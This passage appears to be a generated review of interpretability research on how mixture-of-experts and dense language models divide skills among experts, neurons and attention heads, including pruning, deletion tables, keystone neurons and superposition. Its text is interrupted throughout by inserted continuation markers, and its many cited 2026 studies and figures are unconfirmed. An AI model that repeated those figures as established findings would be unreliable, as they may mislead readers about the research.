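Results can also depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to process an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but different ones once it began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them based on a single handwritten paragraph. The prediction loss on prompts about four subjects rose by less than 10%, but the loss on answers rose substantially. Researchers who tested only prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts in each layer were nearly useless.

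### Experts with narrow operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in tokens or broad subjects.

They first compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models by testing how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts. The best neurons in the mixture-of-experts models did better. However, the method takes the best result from any expert in any layer. For each concept, that means choosing from 1,024 results in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers of 64 experts, but only one per layer in a dense model. Having more results to choose from makes a high best score more likely, even if the typical neuron is no better at identifying a concept.

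Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they ranked texts by its largest weighted output on any token and gave the top 20 to a language model, which described the expert's role in a sentence. A second model used the description to distinguish 10 texts on which the expert was active from 10 on which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

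To test the descriptions causally, they wrote new sentences intended to activate a given expert. In "address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should respond to the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that raised the target word's score most. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80% of the time. This 80% is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts and would leave out a random one 87.5% of the time. The better evidence is how consistently the router selected the expert on the sentences meant for it.

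Herbst and colleagues also divided OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far each expert's promoted tokens differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference rose sharply and was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as further evidence that experts perform narrow operations. Some increase with more clusters is almost inevitable, since combining small clusters into large ones can hide differences but not create them. Still, the size of the gap suggests that these experts do more than favour a broad subject.

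Closing a bracket is a small part of a skill such as writing a correct LaTeX document, which also requires grammar, layout commands and mathematics. Even an expert perfectly specialized in brackets would therefore be only one of many components needed for that skill.

### Experts with many unrelated functions

Lasy and colleagues reach a different conclusion about what a whole expert does. They used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE into learned features. For each expert, they then found the 20 features that best predicted its selection. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

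If an expert handled one subject, its features should fall into one cluster. If they were a random selection, they should fall into about

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. The observed averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices, for example. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization: each expert covers many small domains that have little to do with one another.

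They interpret the gap between 11 and 16.6 as a sign that experts keep some coherence. But the formula assumes clusters of equal size. If some clusters are much larger, random features fall into those more often and occupy fewer clusters overall, so unequal sizes may explain part of the gap.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated domains might share an expert. Domains that rarely occur together interfere less when they use the same neurons. Load balancing may also force the router to split text on one subject across experts, particularly in small batches.

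Descriptions of experts based on many features at once predicted routing with F1 scores of 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 in OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most common tokens. Context therefore helps to predict routing, although these descriptions still leave much of it unexplained.

Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 and 0.31 in the same test, far below the 0.8 they reported. The two evaluations differ in difficulty. Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative texts, so answering "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative texts, for which the same strategy gives 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also drew their positive texts from the expert's strongest responses, while Lasy and colleagues included any text in which the router selected the expert. Both descriptions would be accurate if an expert had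 a clear, narrow function in its strongest responses and many others the rest of the time.

### Neurons for a domain across several experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron's importance for a collection of texts as

I = ‖v‖ √(Σₜ (pₜaₜ)²)

where v is the neuron's output vector, aₜ is its activation on token t, and pₜ is the router's weight for its expert, which is zero if the router does not select that expert.

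They used nine types of text: conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as running text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code. For each type, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, then repeated this with a second sample of documents. Neuron sets from two samples of the same type overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different types and about 6% expected for random sets.

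Vocabulary could produce this difference, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tokens that occurred in all the samples. There were 6 to 11 such tokens, depending on the model, and they made up 9–16% of the text.

| Model | Same type, all tokens | Different types, all tokens | Same type, shared tokens | Different types, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
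| Qwen3.5 | 66% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6 | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5 | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

Overlap between types rose, so tokens account for part of the gap, but 74–91% of it remained. This comparison is close to the same-token test that distinguishes networks A and B, in which B would show no gap.

For each type of text, 13–23% of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons important for that type alone, together accounting for 66–83% of them. These experts received 4–26 percentage points more of the routing on new text of that type than on other text. Experts are therefore used more for certain domains but also process text from others.

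Different types of text rely on different neurons even within the same expert. If routing fully explained the results, the neurons within each expert would rank in the same order for every type of text, and different types would share 29–49% of their important neurons instead of 15–24%.

Specialization by domain is still different from specialization by skill, and which neurons were important depended heavily on the text's format. Averaged over several cutoffs, running text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their important neurons, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. A set of "medical neurons" identified from running text would therefore leave out many that matter in a medical exam.

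The neurons inside experts also changed more during training than the experts did. Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's routing hardly changed between checkpoints. In the same model, Zhou and colleagues found that importance rankings at consecutive checkpoints had a correlation of 0.92 for experts and 0.84 for neurons. Between the first and last pretraining checkpoints, the correlation for neurons was only 0.45. A router can keep sending a token to the same expert while that expert's neurons take on different functions.

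### Pruning by neuron and by expert

If domains depend on particular neurons within experts, developers should be able to shrink a model more safely by removing neurons than by removing whole experts. Zhou and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which neurons to keep. RAMPr-L adds up a neuron's importance over 11 domains. RAMPr-D divides each importance score by the layer's total for that domain, then takes the neuron's highest result across domains, which protects neurons that matter to only one domain.

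With 75% of the neurons, the models kept 90–98% of their original performance on average. With 50%, they kept 61–88% under RAMPr-L and 44–86% under RAMPr-D. The table compares average scores on 11 tests with those of REAP, a method that removes whole experts.

| Model | Share kept | Original | RAMPr-L | RAMPr-D | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75% | 74.7 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
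| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 78.5 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 60.8 |

Removing neurons worked better in one case and removing experts worked better in the other, so these results do not show that neurons are always the better unit.

Changing the texts used to choose the neurons greatly affected programming performance. Under RAMPr-L with all 11 domains, the halved Qwen3 model solved only 4% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test. It solved 66.8% when Zhou and colleagues instead chose the neurons using five domains of running text, and it still kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. The neurons needed for programming evidently differ from those that rank highest over all domains, but the model can answer multiple-choice questions with many of the same ones.

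In the reverse experiment, Zhou and colleagues switched off the 10% of neurons that mattered most for one type of text. Without the top neurons for conversational text, Qwen3's accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-option test of ambiguous pronouns, fell from 70.3% to 51.4%, about chance. Removing the same number of neurons by RAMPr left accuracy at 71.6%. The model clearly depends on the important neurons, but a drop on one test does not show that they are separable.

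### Disagreements about facts and about grain

Many of these findings seem to conflict because the studies measure specialization at different levels, from single neurons to whole experts, but they can all be right. Suppose a layer has two experts, X and Y, with four neurons each, and the router sends each token to one of them. X receives digits and function words, and Y receives nouns and punctuation. In X, neurons 1 and 2 fire in arithmetic text and neurons 3 and 4 in poetry. In Y, neurons 5 and 6 fire in arithmetic text and neurons 7 and 8 in poetry. In both kinds of text, half of the tokens go to each expert.

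| What a researcher measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of each kind of text that goes to X | 50% for both |
| Expert that receives the digit 7 | X, in both kinds of text |
| Kinds of token that X processes | two, with little in common |
| Neurons that fire in both kinds of text | none |

The first result suggests that there is no specialization by subject, the second that routing depends only on the token, the third that experts have unrelated functions, and the fourth that specialization by subject is complete. Deleting either expert would damage both arithmetic and poetry, but deleting neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 would remove only the layer's contribution to arithmetic.

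The disagreement between Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues is largely of this kind, since one study describes an expert's strongest responses and the other describes its whole range of responses. The same is largely true of the apparent conflict between OpenMoE's even use of experts across subjects and the domain-specific neurons that Zhou and colleagues found.

The claim that a token uses the same experts regardless of context is wrong for at least gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5, but it may be nearly right for OpenMoE. Wang and colleagues attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training, which is plausible for a model that scored 26% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. But Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE. They looked for fixed experts token by token rather than comparing the same token in contrasting contexts. Making that comparison in every layer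 of OpenMoE, including its earlier checkpoints, would show whether its router ignores context and whether further training changes that.

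## Whether a skill can be removed by removing its neurons

Routing records and co-activation graphs show which parts of a network respond to which text. Testing claim (4), that a skill has its own removable neurons, requires damaging the network and seeing which skills it loses. Zhang and colleagues disturbed groups of neurons in T5, and Zhou and colleagues switched off neurons inside experts. In both cases, the models got worse at the tasks in question, but the claim also requires their other skills to survive.

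### The deletion table

To test for separability, a researcher chooses a set of neurons for each skill, deletes one set at a time, and measures the model on every skill. If Lⱼ is the model's loss on skill j, the entry in row i and column j of the resulting table is

Dᵢⱼ = Lⱼ(without set i) − Lⱼ(full model)

If claim (4) is true, entries should be large on the diagonal, where the deleted set and the tested skill match, and near zero everywhere else. A diagonal entry is large enough only if the model then does no better on that skill than chance or than a model that never learned it. If accuracy falls by 2 points on the matching skill and by 0.2 points on the others, the deletion is selective but has removed very little of the skill.

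Network B from the eight-neuron example has no neurons for arithmetic, but deleting its digit neurons would still produce a large entry on the diagonal, because digits are much more common in arithmetic text than in poetry. Three controls help catch such mistakes.

Deleting active neurons usually does more harm than deleting less active ones, and neurons chosen for their response to arithmetic are active on arithmetic. A fair comparison therefore deletes random sets of neurons that fire about as often on the same text and have outputs of about the same size. Deleting random sets also shows which skills are fragile. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) describes Llama-3.2 models that lost knowledge but still followed instructions after pruning that did not target any skill. Without results for random sets, readers could mistake that kind of fragility for separability.

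The researcher should also measure the damage on tasks that were not used to choose the neurons and that are written differently. If the arithmetic set was chosen using sums written in digits, the test should include sums written in words, which would reveal network B's digit neurons.

Finally, brief retraining should not restore the skill. If the model relearns the skill much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, most of the skill was still in the remaining weights. This control matters most to a developer who wants to delete a dangerous ability before releasing a model, since anyone who has the weights can retrain them.

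### Early experiments

In 2022, Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues identified "skill neurons", whose activations predicted the correct labels in individual classification tasks. Disturbing these neurons made the models worse at the tasks. These tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, involve narrow skills, and later researchers studied broader abilities.

*Dissecting Large Language Models*, by Pochinkov and Schoots, introduced selective pruning, which removes the neurons that matter most to a target ability relative to overall performance. It found specialized neurons in both feedforward and attention layers. In Pochinkov's early figures, from *LLM Modularity*, separability depended heavily on which skills were compared. Coding and general text were about 45–65% separable in smaller models and up to 65–75% in larger ones. Python and other programming languages were only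 about 0–20% separable in smaller models and 20–35% in larger ones.

These figures could mean that neurons implement skills or that they respond to tokens. We would expect Python and Java to share neurons in either case, because the two languages require much of the same reasoning and also have brackets, operators and keywords in common.

### Seven functions in two chat models

In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) produced a full deletion table for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They used a public dataset of instructions labeled with the abilities each one requires, and grouped the labels into seven functions: coding, ethics, knowledge, linguistic analysis, mathematics, translation and writing. They sampled 1,000 instructions for each function, excluding any that required more than one function.

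For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over an instruction and scored how well this average distinguished one function's instructions from the rest, using average precision as in *Emergent Modularity*. They then zeroed the 5% of neurons that scored highest for one function, about 23,000 of Llama's 459,000, and measured perplexity on all seven functions. The table gives the percentage rise in Llama's perplexity.

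| Neurons deleted for | Coding | Ethics | Knowledge | Linguistic | Maths | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | **112** | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ethics | 10 | **210** | 21 | 14 | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| Knowledge | 67 | 296 | **122** | 81 | 79 | 184 | 86 |
| Linguistic | 16 | 8 | 7 | **59** | 7 | 26 | 10 |
| Maths | 15 | 3 | 9 | 10 | **147** | 9 | 7 |
| Translation | 13 | 10 | 12 | 26 | 5 | **444** | 11 |
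| Writing | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 9 | **32** |

In six of the seven rows, the matching function degraded most, and its perplexity rose 4 to 35 times as much as the average for the other functions. The exception was the row for knowledge neurons, where deletion harmed the ethics function more than the knowledge function, and more than deleting the ethics neurons did.

In Mistral, removing the translation neurons caused the widest damage. Perplexity rose by 9,243% on translation and by 241–477% on everything else. Xiao and colleagues suspect that sets like this one included resident neurons, which are active on most inputs.

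Percentage increases in perplexity exaggerate these contrasts, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In Mistral, the percentage increase on translation is 24 times the average increase elsewhere, but the corresponding increases in loss are 4.5 and about 1.6, a ratio of less than three.

The deletions did not remove the skills completely either. With perplexity up 32% on writing tasks, Llama typically assigned the correct token about three-quarters of its previous probability. On coding tasks, it assigned just under half. This is real damage, but a model whose perplexity on code has doubled might still write a working program, which perplexity does not measure.

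Xiao and colleagues also used none of the three controls: deleting random sets of neurons, testing on a separate set of tasks and retraining the models. They found the most selective neurons for coding, mathematics and translation, and attribute this to how different such text looks from ordinary English. The neurons could therefore be responding to symbols and foreign words. They also left out instructions that needed several functions, which made a clean separation between functions easier to obtain, since many real requests, such as explaining a program in French, need more than one.

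The top sets for different functions overlapped very little, with similarity mostly between 0 and 0.04, compared with 0.05 for random sets. This follows largely from the scoring rule, so it is weak evidence of separate parts. A neuron that ranks every coding instruction above the others cannot do the same for mathematics, and a neuron equally important to all seven functions scores about as badly as a random one. The method could thus find separate sets even in a model whose skills mostly depend on shared neurons.

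### Choosing neurons by their effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the model's answer. They wrote pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each neuron the score

sᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activations on the original and alternative problem, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer. A neuron scores highly if it distinguishes the two problems and the answer depends on it. A neuron that only responds to the plus sign has the same activation on both, so it scores about zero.

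The 46 tasks covered four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then intervened on these neurons while the model performed each of the other tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

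The sets from other domains are a demanding control because they are the same size and each matters to some task. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of separability than Xiao and colleagues' table. The pattern held in all six models, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

However, the main experiment replaced activations instead of deleting neurons. Each chosen neuron received the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. If a neuron helps to represent the last digit of a sum, replacing its activation makes it represent the wrong digit, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Setting the neuron to zero only removes its contribution. Han and colleagues compared the two interventions in Qwen2.5-32B and found these average losses of accuracy, in percentage points.

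| Source of the neurons | Replaced: same domain | Replaced: other domains | Zeroed: same domain | Zeroed: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Zeroing the neurons still had a selective effect. In formal reasoning, it reduced performance about nine times as much within the domain as outside it. But a loss of 6 points leaves most of the skill in place, so other parts of the model must be able to support it without these neurons.

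Intervening on more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective. When Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the top 0.05% of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. With the top 5%, it fell by 43.0 and 16.6 points. No set size they tried eliminated one domain while leaving the others nearly intact.

They also checked whether shared vocabulary could explain which tasks used the same neurons. They sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. These clusters scored 0.78, while clusters based on the wording of the prompts scored at most 0.39, even with a model designed to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. Similar wording therefore explains some of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

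GPT-2, a small model, could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 was given the same prompts as the larger models, so the prompts alone cannot have produced the pattern in those models.

### Results from other models and components

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports both the result that claim (4) predicts and its opposite. The experiment suppressed the 0.5% of neurons with the most influence on one of seven tasks, then tested the model on all seven. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b, performance fell almost to zero on the chosen task but tended to stay the same on the others. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, performance collapsed on nearly every task, no matter which task's neurons were suppressed.

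A score near zero, though, could mean either that the model has lost the skill or that it can still work out the answer but can no longer present it in the required form. To tell these failures apart, a researcher could test the same skill in a different format or ask the model to choose between two given answers.

Shared neurons may explain some of the cases where removing one task's neurons also affects other tasks. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that after neurons that mattered to many tasks were excluded, the remaining neurons mainly affected their own task. This supports the existence of task-specific neurons, but the model also used the excluded neurons to perform each task, so a task's own neurons may not be enough to perform it.

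*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that zeroing the neurons specific to a culture raised perplexity mainly on text about that culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. About 76% of the increase came from culture neurons that were not also specific to a language. However, knowledge of a culture is closer to a set of facts than to a skill.

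Attention heads may be easier to separate by skill than some neuron experiments suggest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads substantially damaged a chosen ability, such as mathematics, coding or rhyming, but left general language ability largely intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top mathematics heads lowered performance on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a separate arithmetic test. Heads identified on one dataset also mattered on others that tested the same ability.

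This result at least partly passes the control for new tasks. It also complicates the search for skill neurons, because a skill may depend on a few attention heads that experiments deleting only feedforward neurons would miss. Removing more than five heads had diminishing effects, so some of the ability may have remained.

### Keystone neurons

Some neurons appear to be necessary for every skill. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for them with only four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. They recorded each neuron's average activation while the model answered, ignoring signs, and kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their part of the network for all four prompts. They then zeroed a growing share of these, starting with the most active, until the model's abilities collapsed. They call the neurons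 in this set keystone neurons.

Llama-3.1-8B has only 30 keystone neurons among about 1.2 million, and its chat version has 90. These totals include channels in the attention layers as well as feedforward neurons. The table compares deleting the keystone neurons with deleting the same number of random ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity is measured on web text.

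| Model | Neurons deleted | MMLU: full / keystone / random | Perplexity: full / keystone / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 71% / 0% / 71% | 12 / 522 / 12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 387 | 53% / 0% / 52% | 30 / 340 / 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 82% / 0% / 82% | 16 / 20 / 17 |

Accuracy also fell to zero on tests of mathematics, programming and multilingual reasoning. Ji and colleagues identified the neurons using five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets overlapped by 74–97% on average, depending on the model. Removing larger random sets of neurons did not cause the same collapse, and neither did removing neurons with large weights.

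A model can score zero without having lost all its knowledge. Guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, because each question has four options, so these models must have stopped giving valid answers. Qwen3-8B could still predict web text fairly well, so it may have kept much of what it knew but lost the ability to generate a usable answer.

Keystone neurons are active on nearly all inputs, but accuracy apparently depends on their exact values on each token. When Ji and colleagues fixed these neurons in Llama at their average activation, accuracy was still zero.

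Their random deletions also show why a control needs more than one random set. Deleting 126 random neurons barely changed Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU but lowered its score on a mathematics test from 94% to 64%. If a researcher had labelled those neurons "mathematics neurons", the drop would have looked like strong evidence for the label.

If the set of neurons identified for a skill includes a few keystone neurons, deleting the set could damage every skill. This might explain the general collapse of the Qwen3 models in the legal study, as well as the effects of deleting knowledge neurons in Llama and translation neurons in Mistral. Researchers could test this by excluding the keystone neurons from each set and repeating the deletion.

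Keystone neurons are compatible with claim (4), since arithmetic could depend on both a shared core and neurons of its own. But they rule out the idea that each skill runs on a completely separate part of the network. Training the shared core alone can also improve a skill. When Ji and colleagues retrained only the keystone neurons' weights, the models improved at mathematics and safety tasks at least as much as with full retraining.

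### Superposition

If individual neurons contribute to several skills, no method of choosing neurons can separate those skills cleanly. Superposition is one theory of how this mixing happens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains it as a layer with n dimensions representing many more than n features, such as "this text is French", each with its own direction.

These directions cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature slightly changes the values that the network reads for the others. In a space with n dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n. If k features are active with equal strength, their combined interference with another feature is about

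√(k/n)

With 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, the interference between features is about 10% of a feature's strength. With 4,096 active features, it is 100%, which makes active features indistinguishable from inactive ones. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at a time.

Neurons that fire sparsely can each help represent several features. Suppose a third eight-neuron network, E, represents each feature with a different pair of neurons. The 28 possible pairs can represent 28 features, and each neuron helps represent seven of them. When one feature is active, exactly two neurons fire, and the pair identifies the feature. When two features are active, the code can become ambiguous. For example, neurons 1 to 4 all fire whether the active pairs are 1–2 and 3–4 or 1–3 and 2–4.

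E has an activation sparsity of 75% when one feature is active, the same as networks A and B. But suppose arithmetic uses the four features with the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. To damage all four features, a researcher has to delete at least one neuron from each pair. If the researcher deletes exactly one from each, four neurons remain, and only the six features that use pairs of those neurons are unharmed. Whichever four neurons are deleted, 18 of the 24 features unrelated to arithmetic are also damaged.

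Sparse firing thus permits dedicated neurons, as in A, but it also lets skills share neurons without interfering with each other, as in E. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that interference between features makes the effects of an intervention hard to predict.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise, including one in which a layer has no more features than neurons but the features' directions do not line up with individual neurons.

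For example, one feature might raise the activations of two neurons equally, while another raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's by the same amount. These features are at right angles, so they do not interfere with each other, but deleting either neuron would damage both. Deleting a direction, by subtracting one feature's contribution from the activations, would remove that feature and leave the other intact. A skill may therefore be separable even when deleting neurons fails to isolate it, because it may correspond to a direction rather than to individual neurons.

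### The case for neurons as units

In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are better units of analysis than the superposition hypothesis suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of a model's computations in terms of neurons can be as compact as one in terms of the features learned by sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's output on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step of finding the state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

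Nick Cammarata goes further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that much of the classic evidence for mixed neurons was misread. One famous neuron in an early image model fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones. For example, a language neuron for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

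The Qwen3-32B audit that produced the 90% estimate also found that about 7% of neuron poles have two related functions and that 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata led at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the 90% and 1.7% figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

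This large change for the same model reflects both better tools and a different standard. If "pointed shapes" counts as one meaning, other categories broad enough to cover most of what a neuron responds to might count too. To test a description independently, researchers could ask people to predict from it alone how the neuron will respond to new inputs, including ones that activate it weakly.

The evidence that individual neurons are interpretable is weaker in image models. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small automated evaluation using images generated to show what 100 random neurons and 100 learned features respond to. The neurons had a success rate of only 28%, and the learned features were substantially easier to interpret.

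In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes to two unrelated concepts at once. This helps explain what a neuron is doing on a particular token, but it does not show that the neuron has the same function on every token. In network E, each neuron helps represent seven features. When only one feature is active, the neuron contributes only to that feature, but deleting the neuron damages all seven.

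Hindustan Times reports Neel Nanda's concern that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that looks harmless could play a different role when it fires together with another. When a neuron is deleted, its rare and weak effects matter as much as its main meaning, because unexpected damage to other skills would come from losing those effects.

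Even a complete description of a neuron with a single meaning would not make it safe to delete, because several skills may depend on it. For example, the model might use a neuron that fires only on negation to evaluate a logical argument, find a bug in a conditional statement, translate a refusal, and understand that a patient is not allergic to penicillin.
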